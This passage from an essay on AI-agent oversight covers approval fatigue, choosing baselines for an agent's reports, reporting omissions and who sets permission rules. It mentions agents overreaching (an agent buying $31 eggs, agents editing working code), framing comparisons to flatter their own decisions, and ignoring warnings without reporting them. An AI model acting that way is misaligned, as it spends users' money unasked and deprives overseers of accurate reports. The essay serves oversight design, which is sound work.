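Most prompts are for harmless commands, so 97% could be about right. To find out whether people were reading them, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was using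 the results to justify a change to its product. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain without some loss of attention.

Some people would have trouble knowing what they were approving even if they read every prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command rather than its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed everything in advance.

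Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems make consequences and reversibility clearer, and let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A comparison with inaction would help make the consequences clearer, because an agent has to work out what a command does to work out what difference it makes. It wouldn't help an overseer who has stopped reading, so any rule also has to limit how many reports she gets.

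### Arguments over a fixed rule

The main argument for always starting with inaction is that an agent should have to justify intervening in other people's affairs. The rule might stop some pointless actions. The coding agents that edited repaired code would have had to forecast what would happen if they left it alone, and checking would have told them that it already worked. (An agent that never checked could still get the forecast wrong.)

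A standard comparison also helps an overseer who has ten minutes to review twenty requests, because she can begin with those where inaction would do the most harm. If the company sets the comparison, the agent can't choose one that makes its decision look good.

Using inaction as the default comparison treats the existing state of affairs as acceptable. Suppose a company has promised to delete customer records within 30 days, but a fault has preserved some for 90. An agent that proposes deleting them has to show that this is better than keeping them. A forecast of inaction can count the broken promise as a harm, but only if the agent knows about the promise and can quantify that harm. It would be simpler to compare each option with keeping the promise, so that an agent that wanted to *retain* the records would have to explain why.

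Another objection is that starting with inaction hides better options, such as archiving. The report can cover those options later, but an overseer in a hurry may approve after one sentence, so that sentence should compare the action with both inaction and the better alternative.

Critics can also doubt that the rule prevents flattery. The agent can't choose the foil, but it may still choose what "nothing" means, for instance whether the routine clearing continues. The defender can reasonably answer that the company should set this meaning too. It can specify that "nothing" means the agent keeps to its approved routines, and require a forecast definite enough to check.

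None of these replies helps with an agent that ignores a warning. Such an agent proposes no action, so the rule never requires it to write a report, however good its comparison would have been. Inaction is therefore a reasonable first comparison for things the agent could have left alone, but it can't be the only standard for an agent that people rely on to act.

### Six questions for choosing the comparison

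An overseer can usually choose the right comparison by answering six questions about the case.

| Question | What the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Is the act optional? | If so, compare it first with not doing it. |
| Does the agent have a standing duty? | If so, compare what it does with performing the duty normally, and require an explanation if it does less. |
| Is the situation stable? | If it could get much worse before anyone responds, compare the act with the safest fallback. |
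| Is anyone else in charge? | If so, forecast what they would do, and consider leaving the decision to them. |
| Did the agent create the hazard? | If so, also measure the change from the last state the overseer approved. |
| Can the effect be undone? | If the act is permanent and waiting is not, work out what a short delay would cost. |

If the answers conflict, the first choice of comparison should be the safest fallback, because almost any decision looks good compared with a disastrous alternative. The second choice is a standing duty, and inaction is the comparison in all other cases.

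In the disk example, the agent has a duty to keep the server running, but deleting the logs is only one way to do that. The report should compare deletion with leaving the logs alone and with archiving them, which would also keep the server running. Deletion is permanent and the disk won't fill until 08:00, so the overseer loses almost nothing by spending an hour at 22:00 finding out whether the archive is available.

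The answers differ more in these three cases:

| | Buying groceries | Steering a moving car | Seeing a warning while monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional? | Yes | No | No |
| Standing duty? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stable? | Yes | No | Unknown until somebody looks |
| Anyone else in charge? | The user | A driver, if there is time to alert him | The engineer on call, if she hears about it |
| Agent created the hazard? | No | Sometimes, by driving too fast | Usually not |
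| Can it be undone? | Perhaps, with a refund | Not after a crash | An unnecessary alert wastes a few minutes |
| First comparison | Not buying | The safest fallback | Sending an alert |

### An optional purchase

AARP, an American organisation for older people, recalls an early failure in which OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promises that Operator's successor will ask permission before "actions of consequence", which AARP reports include purchases.

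Inaction is the right first comparison here, and it may be the only one the user needs. Suppose she passes a shop on her way home that sells a dozen eggs for $6. If the agent does nothing, she buys them there, so the agent's $31 purchase leaves her $25 worse off. The agent can find this out with a short question instead of a long report: "Shall I buy a dozen eggs for $31? If you say no, I won't order anything."

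Sellers can make an optional purchase look urgent. If a website shows a countdown to the end of a sale, the agent might report that doing nothing will cost the user a $10 discount. That is a loss only if she wants the item and the price goes up. The agent should state that the deadline comes from the seller, and compare buying now with both buying later at the likely price and not buying at all.

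### A moving vehicle

An agent driving a car can't stop for approval at every bend, so its report has to come afterwards. The report should compare what the agent did with the safest fallback, such as a controlled stop, not with what would have happened if it had stopped steering.

Some of the agent's decisions on the same journey are still optional. Before it sets off, it can compare the trip with staying parked. On a clear road, it can compare overtaking a lorry with staying behind it at a safe distance. In that case, "doing nothing" means continuing to drive normally, and overtaking has to be worth the extra risk. If overtaking saves 30 seconds, the agent should report that saving rather than say it avoided a crash.

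If the agent has to brake hard because it was driving too fast, the fallback comparison alone would make its decisions look better than they were. Braking may have been the best choice left, but the report should also cover the decision to drive at that speed.

### A monitoring agent that sees a warning

Companies already use agents as monitors. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found groups of calls in which agents checked the health of computer systems, and others in which they watched email and alerted people to urgent business messages. On scales from 1 to 10, the system checks averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, and the email monitoring averaged 1.7 and 7.5. The scores apply to individual calls, so they may understate the danger of a monitor that reads a serious warning and then makes no further call.

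Such an agent's job is to pass on warnings, so sending an alert should be the default comparison, and the agent should have to explain why it didn't send one. An unnecessary alert takes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a missed one could lead to an outage.

Ordinary permission prompts would not reveal the failure. Claude Code normally runs commands it treats as read-only without asking, and Anthropic's list of these commands includes `du`, which shows how much disk space files take up. An agent could run `du`, find that the logs have nearly filled the disk, and stop there without the user seeing a prompt.

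### When doing nothing should trigger a report

An agent can't explain everything it doesn't do, because at any moment there are countless actions it isn't taking, such as restarting the server or emailing the chief executive. Its reports should therefore cover only what it had a duty to do and didn't, just as people blamed Bob for the dead plants because he had promised to water them.

Inaction should trigger a report when four conditions hold:

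- The agent has a duty that covers the event.
- It receives a warning that meets a threshold set in advance.
- It could do something within its permissions, including telling somebody.
- It has done none of these things by a deadline set in advance.

The threshold for explaining inaction should depend on the warning, such as a disk being more than 80% full, not on the agent's estimate of the danger. Otherwise an agent that underestimates dangers would also report fewer of its omissions. The company also shouldn't limit reports to cases where the agent considered an action and rejected it, because an agent that never considered acting would then have nothing to explain.

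The agent might also fail to report its own failure to act. A separate program can catch this by matching the list of warnings against the agent's actions and reports, without judging whether the agent was right. If a warning came in at 14:00 and no action or report matches it by 14:30, the program alerts the overseer.

The report can be short: "The disk passed 80% at 14:00. I haven't sent an alert because a colleague is archiving old logs. I will check again at 15:00 and call the engineer if it is above 82%." From this, the overseer learns why the agent is waiting and what would make it stop. Google's system already records something similar, because its Gemini 3 models have a "wait" action with an intent field like those of the other actions. But a model that simply ends its work never uses that field.

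### How many reports this would produce

Suppose an agent checks each of 50 servers every five minutes, which makes 14,400 checks a day. If it reported every check after which it did nothing, and each report took ten seconds to read, the overseer would need up to 40 hours to read one day's reports.

The four conditions greatly reduce this. Say the checks produce 200 warnings a day, and the agent deals with 140 of them or passes them on. If 45 of the remaining 60 repeat a warning it has already explained, the overseer gets 15 new reports, which take 15 minutes at a minute each.

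Requests for approval could take much longer than reports of inaction. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI uses Codex internally. Under manual approval, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user, which would take six hours at 30 seconds each. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven, and in three of those seven cases the agent stopped to ask the user. The proportions vary with the task and the settings, but 15 reports of inaction are few compared with the 720 requests under manual approval, though many compared with the three times the agent stopped to ask.

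The company could cut the number further by interrupting the overseer only when inaction has an expected cost above $1,000. If three of the 15 reports meet that threshold, the other 12 can go in a daily list. The list should include their total expected cost, because 12 omissions costing just under $1,000 each would add up to nearly $12,000. Somebody should also check a random sample of the listed reports, in case the agent underestimates the costs.

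On a simple calculation, $1,000 is too high a limit. If reading a report takes a minute of the overseer's time, worth $2, and one report in a hundred leads her to prevent a loss, reading them is worthwhile when that loss would be above $200. But each extra report may make her less attentive to the rest, as happened with the testers who had seen 50 prompts. A company could start with a high limit and lower it if the sample turns up expensive omissions.

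### Who should set the rule

The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the overseer can each control part of what the agent asks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes presets for Codex that users can change. It also describes requirements managed by the users' organisation, which override any text users write for the automatic reviewer. Claude Code also lets administrators choose a default for everyone.

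Developers know how their software works and can add the same fields to every request. Only they can ensure that a refusal has a clear meaning, such as "stop" or "find another way". But they don't know that a particular company has promised to delete records within 30 days or that its engineers start at 07:00. Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce interruptions, and may pay more attention to harmful actions than to harmful omissions. For example, Trębacz and colleagues list the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of the action among the things OpenAI's automated reviewer considers, but they don't list the consequences of not acting.

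The deploying company knows its own duties and who is on call, so it is best placed to define what counts as doing nothing and to set the thresholds for warnings. Its likely mistake is to write one rule for an average server and leave it unchanged for years. It may also care most about avoiding blame, and so demand long justifications when an agent deletes something but none when it ignores a warning.

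The overseer knows most about the case in front of her, for instance that half the morning shift is on holiday. But people aren't especially good at writing rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Some approved or refused each action, some were asked only when the assistant was unsure, and others began by setting standing rules. Salerno and colleagues report that, across 113 people, standing rules blocked less overreach than either other method. Participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the assistant asked.

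An agent shouldn't infer the rule from her past approvals either. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may not reflect a stable preference. At a 97% approval rate, a system that learned from her answers would probably learn to stop asking, whether she agreed with the requests or was only tired.

It makes sense to divide the job. The developer can supply the fields for inaction and alternatives, and explain what a refusal does. The company can define the agent's duties, the meaning of "nothing" and the events that require a report. The overseer can ask for more detail in a particular case, or correct a forecast when she knows better. If she wants to switch off reports of inaction, someone else at the company should have to agree, because neither of them would then hear about the warnings the agent ignores.
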